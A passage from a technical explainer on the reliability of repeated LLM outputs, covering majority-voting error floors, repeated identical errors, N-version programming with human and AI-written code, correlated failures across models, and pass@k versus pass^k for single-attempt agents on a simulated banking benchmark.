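| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

Majority voting removes a good part of the failures on AIME but a much smaller part on GPQA Diamond, where even the best of these models has a wrong answer as its most common one on about 27% of the questions. A model's accuracy with one answer poorly predicts the accuracy that voting approaches as more answers are sampled. GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B have almost the same single-answer accuracy on AIME, but their voting limits differ by ten points, although that is only three questions.

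A system can get close to the limit without drawing 80 answers every time. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once the evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one passes a threshold. On MATH-500, an average of three samples per question matched a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of 100. Stopping early reduces the number of samples needed but does not lower the error floor.

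Mixing models can lower the error rate that remains however many samples are drawn. Suppose two models each give the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, but the wrong answer is different for each model. With samples from either model alone, the vote converges on that model's wrong answer. In an equal mixture, the right answer gets 40% of the votes and each of the two wrong answers gets 22.5%, so the vote converges on the right answer.

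On AIME 2025, the accuracy of majority voting approaches 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and about 73% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as the number of samples grows. A weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%, but that is a gain of only one question over GPT-OSS-20B, and the weights were chosen using the answers to the same 30 questions. In a fairer test, Komiyama and colleagues chose weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. The mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

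### Small losses on most questions

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the success rate on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models that don't reason at length. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the success rate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

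The limit explains both results. If the right answer has a probability of 20% and isn't the most likely answer, a single sample is right one time in five and a large vote almost never is. If it has a probability of 40% and is the most likely answer, a large vote raises accuracy by about 60 points. Voting can therefore lower accuracy slightly on many questions while raising it a lot on a few. The percentages of worsened questions exaggerate the harm because they include very small drops. But when the right answer isn't the most likely one, a user who asks the same question repeatedly will almost never get it from a large vote, though single samples would sometimes give it.

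Trusting the vote only when the answers agree would have been an unreliable safeguard for these models. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

### What two answers per question reveal about the limit

On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so a large vote succeeds only if p, the chance that a single answer is right, is above one half. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, worked out what two answers per question reveal about voting accuracy when the right answers are known. The share of questions the model gets right both times equals the average of p². Together with the average of p, this gives the variance of p across questions.

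The variance limits the range of possible voting accuracies but doesn't determine the exact value. The table applies Liu's formulas to two hypothetical models that are each right 80% of the time.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 70% | 79% |
| One right, one wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 19% |
| Possible accuracy with three votes | 80.0% to 87.5% | 79.1% to 81.0% |
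| Possible accuracy with unlimited votes | 60% to 100% | 78% to 82% |

Two answers per question are enough to show that voting is nearly useless for Model E. They barely narrow the range of accuracies that Model D could approach with more votes, because p, the probability of a correct answer, could be just above or just below one half on the questions it answers inconsistently.

Majority voting cannot raise accuracy by more than the rate at which two sampled answers to the same question disagree. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If p is above one half, unlimited voting raises accuracy by 1 − p. Two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 1 − p because 2p is at least one. If p is below one half, voting can only lower accuracy. Averaging over all questions gives the bound.

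Liu tested three small models on two yes-or-no language tasks. At low temperature, Qwen2.5-7B gave differing answers on only about 0.6% of the examples in one task, which limited the gain from voting over three answers to 0.46 percentage points. Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature with one answer each, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes.

These upper bounds apply only to questions with two possible answers. When there are more, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes, as in the dolphin problem.

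### Fifteen identical wrong answers

A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model repeats across independent samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are on two sets of short factual questions, SciQ and TriviaQA. For each question they took the model's greedy answer, and if it was wrong they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Even when all 15 agree, the model could still have up to an 18% chance of giving some other answer, by the same calculation as the rule of three, but a majority vote would almost never pick it.

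Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The models date from 2024, and the sampling temperature was fairly low. A higher temperature would probably make some of the repeated answers vary.

Tan and colleagues also tested several ways to detect wrong answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. Each figure is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

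| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The third row follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors are those where the samples agree, so a detector that relies on disagreement can't find them, and correct answers that vary a little look more suspicious. The other rows are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because those detectors don't compare samples.

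The second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times larger and presumably got some of the rest right, so the low figure reflects its greater knowledge as well as different mistakes.

The size of the second model also affects detection. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier on the model's own activations scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. A classifier on the large Llama alone scored 0.874, so most of that gain came from having a stronger model check the answer. The check needs only one pass through the second model, but it also requires labelled training examples and access to the activations.

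### The same weights with and without reasoning

Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause of these errors. One possibility is that reasoning at length makes a model converge on a single answer, right or wrong. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't test this, since the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights.

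Eight model setups each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for 74,944 samples in total. The setups were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models for a broader comparison. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same. If four of six wrong answers are the same and the other two differ from those four and from each other, this chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

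The table shows this chance averaged over questions and the share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were right. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions from many subjects.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers coincide, 8B (off → on) | Wrong answers coincide, 32B (off → on) | Fewer than half right, 8B (off → on) | Fewer than half right, 32B (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
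| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all come out this way about once in 1,000 times. But these ten aren't fully independent, because they share two sets of weights and the same questions. Four of them, taken alone, are also compatible with no change. Althoubi relies mainly on both models showing the effect on all five benchmarks.

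A difference in the questions could also explain this pattern. Reasoning leaves fewer errors, and those may be on harder questions where any model tends to make the same mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only questions with at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, but the effect appeared in the other nine, with a median increase of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before this restriction. This is good evidence that reasoning itself concentrates the errors, at least in Qwen3.

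On MATH-500, the 8B model also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning (339) than without (522), but this result is less convincing because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

The experiment doesn't explain how reasoning concentrates errors. It also doesn't measure the loss of variety from fine-tuning, because both modes use the same trained weights.

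### Why the overall cost nearly cancels

If more than half of the samples are right, the vote succeeds however the errors are distributed. Repeated wrong answers matter only on the remaining questions, and reasoning reduced the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. On some of these questions, none of the eight samples was right, so no vote could have succeeded.

On MATH-500, eight votes reduced the failure rate of Qwen3-8B from 15.6% to 10.6% without reasoning and from 5.2% to 3.6% with reasoning. The reduction in percentage points was about three times as large without reasoning, but voting removed a little under a third of the failures in both cases. The result for the 32B model was similar.

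Concentrated errors should still make voting less accurate on questions where only one to three of the eight samples are right. Across all eight models, voting chose the right answer on 9.8% of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few questions to rule out chance (p = 0.10).

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored higher with one reasoned answer than with eight answers without reasoning, and used fewer tokens. The single answer scored 94.8% with about 5,300 tokens, while the eight answers reached 89.4% with about 9,600 tokens in total.

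### Giving confident answers more weight

If the model were more confident in its right answers, the system could give those answers more weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* considers a hypothetical signal that doubles the weight of every right answer. With this signal, the right answer in the 40% and 45% example would win by 80 to 45.

Real signals helped far less in Althoubi's experiment, which compared seven weighted voting methods with plain voting. The methods weighted votes by measures such as token probabilities, answer length or a combination of six signals. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this gave 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five reached the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance alone.

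The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but the average improvement on MATH-500, the largest benchmark, was only 0.15 percentage points. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence answers before the vote, or votes with more than eight answers.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weighting fails. When all questions were pooled, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence at the final-answer token was somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but within a single question it didn't distinguish between them. Samples that differed from the most common answer usually had confidence just as high. AlphaFold 3's confidence has the same weakness when used to rank structures of a single complex.

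### A model that stumbles on two sevenths

Voting can also concentrate failures on particular inputs, even when a model almost never fails. Kim and colleagues studied this with nine templates based on grade-school maths problems, filling in different names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when a vote among K answers was wrong or tied.

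In one version of a juggling template, Jamie can juggle 168 balls. Half of them, 84, are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue, so 24 are blue. gpt-oss-20b set up the calculation correctly but evaluated 84 × (2/7) as 12 and gave that as its answer. Since 12 is one seventh of 84, it seems to have divided by seven without multiplying by two. It repeated the error across samples, so majority voting didn't help.

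The template allows 31 values for the second fraction, but 2/7 alone accounted for about 82% of the model's failures. A version with 2/7 was therefore about 140 times as likely to fail as a version with another fraction. Most versions with 2/7 still succeeded, and whether one failed also depended on its other numbers. With majority votes among 24 answers, the failure rate for the whole template was 0.034%. If 2/7 also accounted for 82% of failures at that vote size, the failure rate for versions with 2/7 was about 0.9%.

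The other two models had similar weak spots. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures had a recipe with one part water. In these cases, Qwen tended to convert cups into smaller units, which the problem didn't require. On a harvest template, 81% of Gemini's failures had a field size of 35, and one of its repeated errors was miscalculating 35 × 43.

To compare templates, Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly failures were spread over a parameter's values, on a scale where zero is perfectly even. For the most uneven parameter in each of 17 combinations of model and template, the score ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, and six scores were 0.9 or higher.

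Larger votes made failures rarer and more concentrated. On the harvest template, Gemini's failure rate fell from 0.87% with four votes to 0.13% with eight, but only to 0.095% with 16. Unevenness rose from 0.75 with eight votes to 0.97 with 16. This is expected, because extra votes remove random errors but not failures on inputs where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

The flattening may be somewhat exaggerated. To save computation, Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 answers per input, depending on the model, and drew every vote from that store. If the stored answers to an input happen to favour a wrong one, large votes will keep failing on that input, even if votes using new answers would succeed.

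### Estimating a very low failure rate

*Five nines* means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate from randomly drawn inputs, with a standard error of a tenth of the rate, takes about 10 million runs.

Concentrated failures allow a shortcut, which Kim and colleagues based on an older statistical technique called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw inputs at random, run the model and note which parameter values appear in the failures.
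2. Make those values more likely in the next round of inputs, and repeat this for ten rounds.
3. Mix in some inputs drawn evenly from all values, so that failures elsewhere still have a chance to appear.
4. Weight each failure by the input's original probability divided by its new one.

The last step corrects for sampling failure-prone inputs more often than they normally occur. If the sampler picks 2/7 half of the time instead of once in 31, each failure with 2/7 counts as only 2/31 of a failure. The weighted average then estimates the failure rate for ordinary inputs.

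On the harvest template, this gave Gemini's failure rate to the same precision with 156 times fewer runs. A run is a complete vote, so with 16 votes it takes 16 answers. This was by far the largest saving. With the largest votes tested for each model and 10% of inputs drawn evenly, the second largest saving was 17-fold and the median over the 17 combinations was about 4.6-fold. There was no saving on one template, where failures were spread widely. These figures use the best sample sizes found in the experiment, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance.

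The estimates can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. One template, about a fish and its remoras, includes the dolphin problem. With 16 votes on this template, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three are right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen fails about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

The method needs a formula that gives the right answer to every version of a problem, and a short list of parameters that describes the whole range of inputs. Templated school problems meet these conditions unusually well, but ordinary requests meet neither. Without voting, random errors blur the pattern. The savings were generally smaller when each vote used fewer samples.

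All three models are small. On nine combinations of model and template, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini had no failures in about 100,000 majority votes, each over eight answers, so there was no pattern to learn from. Larger models would probably produce more cases without failures on problems this easy. Kim and colleagues suggest using any weak spot the method finds for targeted training or as a test case for later model versions.

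## Independent programs that fail on the same inputs

A vote among one model's answers converges on that model's most common answer, even if it is wrong. Adding other models can correct the error, but only if they make different mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers faced the question of whether different human programmers make different mistakes, and researchers have recently repeated the best-known experiment from that period with AI coding agents.

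In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. With three programs, the majority output can be wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

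### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more, with a heavily tested reference program supplying the right answers.

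The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 127 expected if failures were independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them.

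Some programs failed on the same input because their programmers had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found apparently unrelated errors that tended to cause failures on the same special inputs.

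Critics objected that the students' development methods were too casual. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, where failure rates were available, their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments. A NASA project with 20 programs had also confirmed their result. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had rejected only the assumption of independence, not N-version programming itself.

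### Hard inputs and the limits of a vote

Eckhardt and Lee attributed such results to some inputs being harder than others. Of all the programs that programmers might write for the task, let θ be the share that would fail on a given input. A majority vote of three randomly chosen programs then fails on that input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and the vote's overall failure rate is the average of this probability over inputs.

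In one hypothetical example, no program fails on 99% of the inputs, and at most 10% of programs fail on each remaining input. A single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A vote of five programs is about 100 times more reliable than a single program, but it would be more than 100,000 times more reliable if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

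Adding more programs to a majority vote does not remove failures on inputs where most programs fail (θ above one half). These inputs set a floor on the failure rate, as do questions whose most common answer is wrong when the vote is over samples from a single model.

This model assumes that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs developed by different methods. Suppose methods A and B have failure rates θA and θB on a given input. Two programs, one from each method, both fail on it with probability θA × θB. Averaging over inputs gives

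**probability that both fail = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + Cov(θA, θB)**

For two samples from one model, the covariance is the variance of p, as in the earlier formula. A second model helps by reducing the covariance. If the inputs that are hard for one model are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two models fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

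The task itself can also make failures coincide. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs whose output is true if any of several conditions is true. A wrongly evaluated condition affects the output only if all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false with probability P, and two programs make independent internal errors at rates a and b. The programs visibly fail at rates aP and bP, and visibly fail together at rate abP. This joint rate is 1/P times the product of their visible failure rates, so with P = 0.1, joint failures are ten times as common as they would be if the visible failures were independent. The missile task has many such steps, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case in this respect.

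### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to agents running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random tests.

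The table compares the two experiments. The last row is calculated from the published failure rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
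| Average failures, vote of three, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but voting helped them much less. Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and by only a factor of three for the agents'.

### One mistake in 18 programs

The reason is a single mistake that many of the agents made. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them.

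The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs because of this mistake. A majority vote of three programs would then fail on those inputs if at least two of the three are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible triples. Another 46 triples fail because two of their programs share a much rarer fault. That leaves 11,844 triples without any failures, which matches the number Ron and colleagues report.

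Nearly all triples have either no failures or 419, so almost none is close to the average of 131. Most of the fall from an average of 387 failures for single programs to 131 for triples comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the averages would be 173 for single programs and about 123 for triples. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that the students' programs still improved 11-fold without their worst member. According to Bishop, the most widespread fault in the students' programs affected only four of the 27.

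Choosing three programs at random instead of one raised the chance of getting a system with no failures from 56% to 68%. Of the 11,844 triples without failures, 10,296 included at least two of the 27 flawless programs, which is enough to make a triple flawless. In the other 1,548, at least two programs had faults but never failed together.

Larger votes would help, but slowly. Fewer than half of the programs make the circle mistake, so a large enough majority vote would almost always avoid it. A vote among five randomly chosen programs would still fail on the 419 inputs 27% of the time.

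Requiring all three programs to agree would be more effective, if the system can safely stop when they don't. Swedish railways used this principle with two programs, and signals turned red if their results differed. Among the agents' triples, only 816 (4.7%) consist entirely of programs with the circle mistake. Triples with one or two such programs would stop on the 419 inputs instead of giving a wrong result. But the system would also stop whenever only one program failed.

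### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification with one common mistake is weak evidence about other tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and took five samples for each combination. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and formed votes from the rest. A program or vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test.

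Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much each vote would have gained if its programs had failed independently. Votes of five achieved 0.44 of that gain, which implies that they would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95 with independent failures.

The starting figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with other published counts. Of all the generated programs, 40.2% passed every test and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed others, so only about 68% of the retained programs were fully correct. Either the 0.88 was averaged differently or one of the figures is wrong.

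The problems were also selected, because the researchers excluded those that nearly all or very few earlier programs had solved. None of the twelve models was among the largest available.

### Which kinds of variation helped

The table shows the share of the independent gain that five-program votes achieved when the programs had something in common and when they were mixed.

| What varies | All the same | Mixed |
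|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models reduced shared failures the most, while changing the prompt made hardly any difference. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, and changing the language or prompt often doesn't fix the faulty reasoning. On one problem, 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow came from four models.

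The gain from voting also depends on which models write the programs. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and votes of five programs drawn from these two achieved 0.69 of the gain expected if failures were independent. For Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, two weaker models, a vote of five programs was less reliable than their average single program.

In the missile experiment, changing the agent or the language reduced identical failures much less. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. The figures were 55% for pairs in different languages and 63% for pairs in the same language. One mistake caused most of the failures, so these percentages mainly reflect how widespread that mistake was.

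Programs can also share a mistake and still fail on different inputs. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most failed for the same reason. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how its values were arranged. Voting can still correct a shared mistake if it causes the programs to fail on different inputs.

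### Useful, but far short of independence

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues emphasise how far it falls short of its theoretical promise. Both conclusions fit both sets of results, because in each experiment voting beat the average single program but left many more failures than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

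The best single model is a useful comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for several programs. In the contest experiment, no combination beat it. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and combining it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. In the missile experiment, all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent were flawless, so any one of them would have done better than a vote among programs picked at random. But only the million tests showed this, and a user without such tests may not know which model is best. In that case, voting offers some protection against a bad choice.

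The size of that protection is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues looked at data from the NASA project, in which the programs ran with different simulated sensor failures. Votes among three programs failed 2 to 64 times less often than single programs, depending on the state of the sensors. They also tested the idea that voting helps more as the individual programs improve. The students' data supported it, but the NASA data showed the opposite trend.

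### When the specification is ambiguous

Ron and colleagues' results suggest that difficult geometry caused more of the agents' errors than weaknesses in the specification did, although they attribute most of the errors to the specification. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, and at least two of these programs failed together on 419 inputs. The circle mistake is therefore involved in at least 419 of the 429 joint failures, and the question the programs got wrong has a clear answer.

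The rules about angles were ambiguous because a program can measure an angle from either side. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the task requires limited-precision comparisons, so they can disagree in borderline cases. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, so they failed some tests.

Older experiments provide stronger evidence that ambiguity causes lasting faults. Bishop describes a German project on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Ten of those 12 remained after acceptance testing, compared with eight of the other 92.

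Varying the model, language or prompt cannot supply a detail that the specification leaves out. Suppose a rule applies to objects "within 10 metres" and its author meant to exclude exactly 10 metres. If 70% of programs include it, a majority vote of three programs is wrong on that boundary 78% of the time, and a vote of 11 is wrong 92% of the time. Tests may not reveal the problem, because whoever writes them may also assume that exactly 10 metres is included.

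Ambiguity doesn't always produce a shared fault, though. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program. All seven faults that Bishop reports came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification, but five of them were not shared. Comparing the programs' outputs can expose unshared faults and show developers which part of the specification to clarify.

### Shared errors on medical and general questions

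Models also share errors outside programming. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) examines true-or-false judgments about medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. On one question about how nerve cells transport material, three of four models from different companies were right, although the four averaged only 72% accuracy. A group of mostly GPT models, which averaged 81%, got it wrong because nearly all the GPT models made the same error.

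Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far adding models can help if every pair has the same correlation. In their model, each question has a difficulty that all the models share, and each model adds some random variation of its own. Let α be the accuracy of each model and ρ the correlation between the underlying scores that determine whether two models are right. With an unlimited number of models, the error rate approaches

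**error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)**

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models that are each 80% accurate, the floor is about 12% with a correlation of 0.5, 5% with 0.25 and 0.4% with 0.1. It has the same meaning as the floor in Eckhardt and Lee's model, since it is the share of questions that more than half of the models get wrong.

Some models' errors are more correlated than others', so the choice of models can make a difference. If their errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. Turkmen and colleagues instead add one model at a time, choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. This worked better than picking the most accurate models on all three kinds of task they tested. The method requires questions with known answers to measure which models tend to fail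 together.

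## Agents that get one attempt

Best-of-N, voting and redundant programs all produce several candidates before anyone uses the result, but many systems produce only one. A voice assistant plays the first audio it generates. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task in steps with software tools, may send an irreversible payment.

The failure rate of an agent that gets one attempt is one minus the average of p, the success rate of a single attempt on each input. Two models with the same average therefore fail equally often, however much p varies between inputs. The variation still matters to users because it determines who gets the failures, whether trying again helps, and whether a second run would have given any warning.

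### A thousand users, one retry each

Two of the hypothetical models from the start are Model A, which has p = 0.8 on every input, and Model B, which has p = 1 on 80% of inputs and p = 0 on the rest. Suppose 1,000 users each send one request, spread evenly over the inputs, and anyone who gets a bad output tries once more.

| Number of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First output is bad | 200 | 200 |
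| Still no good output after one retry | 40 | 200 |
| One good and one bad output, if everyone ran the request twice | 320 | 0 |
| At least one bad output in ten runs of the same request | 893 | 200 |
| Ten bad outputs in ten runs | practically 0 | 200 |

A retry works for 160 of the 200 users A failed the first time, and for none of the 200 B failed. If people send the same request every day, nearly all of A's users see an occasional failure, while B fails the same 200 users every time and always works for the other 800.

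A retry only helps users who can recognise a bad output. For other users, the system could run every request twice and withhold the result when the two outputs differ. With Model A, this catches the 320 cases with one good and one bad output, although the first output would have been good in half of them. In another 40 cases both outputs are bad, and the check catches these only if the outputs differ. With Model B, both outputs are bad in all 200 failures, so the check misses every failure where the model repeats the same mistake.

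Repeated test runs show how much a retry would help. The chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds is the average of (1 − p) × p, which equals pass^1 − pass^2. Dividing by the failure rate gives

**chance that a retry succeeds after a failure = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)**

### Eight attempts at each banking task

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent receives a single assignment, such as dividing a partnership's assets, and must find the relevant records, work out the amounts and post the transactions. In the other half, it also deals with a simulated bank employee who answers questions, grants approvals and changes instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every scored requirement.

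The table covers the 25 single-assignment tasks. The last column comes from the formula above.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | Tasks solved 0 / 1–7 / 8 times | pass@8 | pass^8 | Retry succeeds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 6 / 19 / 0 | 76% | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 8 / 11 / 6 | 68% | 24% | 16% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 5 / 19 / 1 | 80% | 4% | 27% |
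| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 5 / 12 / 8 | 80% | 32% | 24% |

Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts and Opus 17, so Gemini leads on pass@8. Opus solved six tasks all eight times and Gemini none, so Opus leads on pass^8. Opus also does better on the first attempt, but Gemini overtakes it after a single retry. Out of 1,000 users with tasks like these, 615 would fail on the first try with Gemini and 580 with Opus. After one retry, 474 would still have no success with Gemini and 487 with Opus.

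pass@8 is the better guide for work such as drafting a recommendation, where a person can look at several drafts and throw out the bad ones. For routine work that a bank repeats every day without review, pass^8 matters more. For one unattended attempt at a randomly chosen task, neither matters, and the comparison is simply 42.0% against 38.5%.

The two measures don't have to trade off, since Sol leads or ties on both. But the contrast is even sharper on the 25 tasks with a simulated employee. Grok solved 22 of them at least once but none every time, while Sol solved 14 at least once and five every time.

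These rankings are uncertain because there are only 25 tasks. Gemini solved six tasks that Opus never did, and Opus solved four that Gemini never did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in pass^8 is better supported but probably exaggerated. Gemini succeeded seven times out of eight on six tasks, and even at p = 0.9 an agent succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. On pass^4, which is less sensitive to a single failure, Opus scored 27.2% and Gemini 12.9%.

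Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so the model may solve some of the "never solved" tasks fairly often.

Other failures are near misses under a strict standard. On an equipment-financing task, 31 of the 32 attempts failed, at least partly because the agent rewrote a note and left out that supporting documents were already attached. Gemini fully succeeded only once, but it averaged 0.94 out of 1 with partial credit. Opus made the same omission and also overpaid the suppliers by $21,320 in five of its eight attempts.

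### The same wrong payment eight times

Some of the repeated failures were identical in every run. In one task, three partners with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% divide $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities and an unpaid $275 debt owed by one of them, Ava. The debt isn't available as cash, but it still counts towards her share. She should receive $16,435, which is 40% of the $59,275 total minus the $7,000 in securities she already holds and the $275 she owes.

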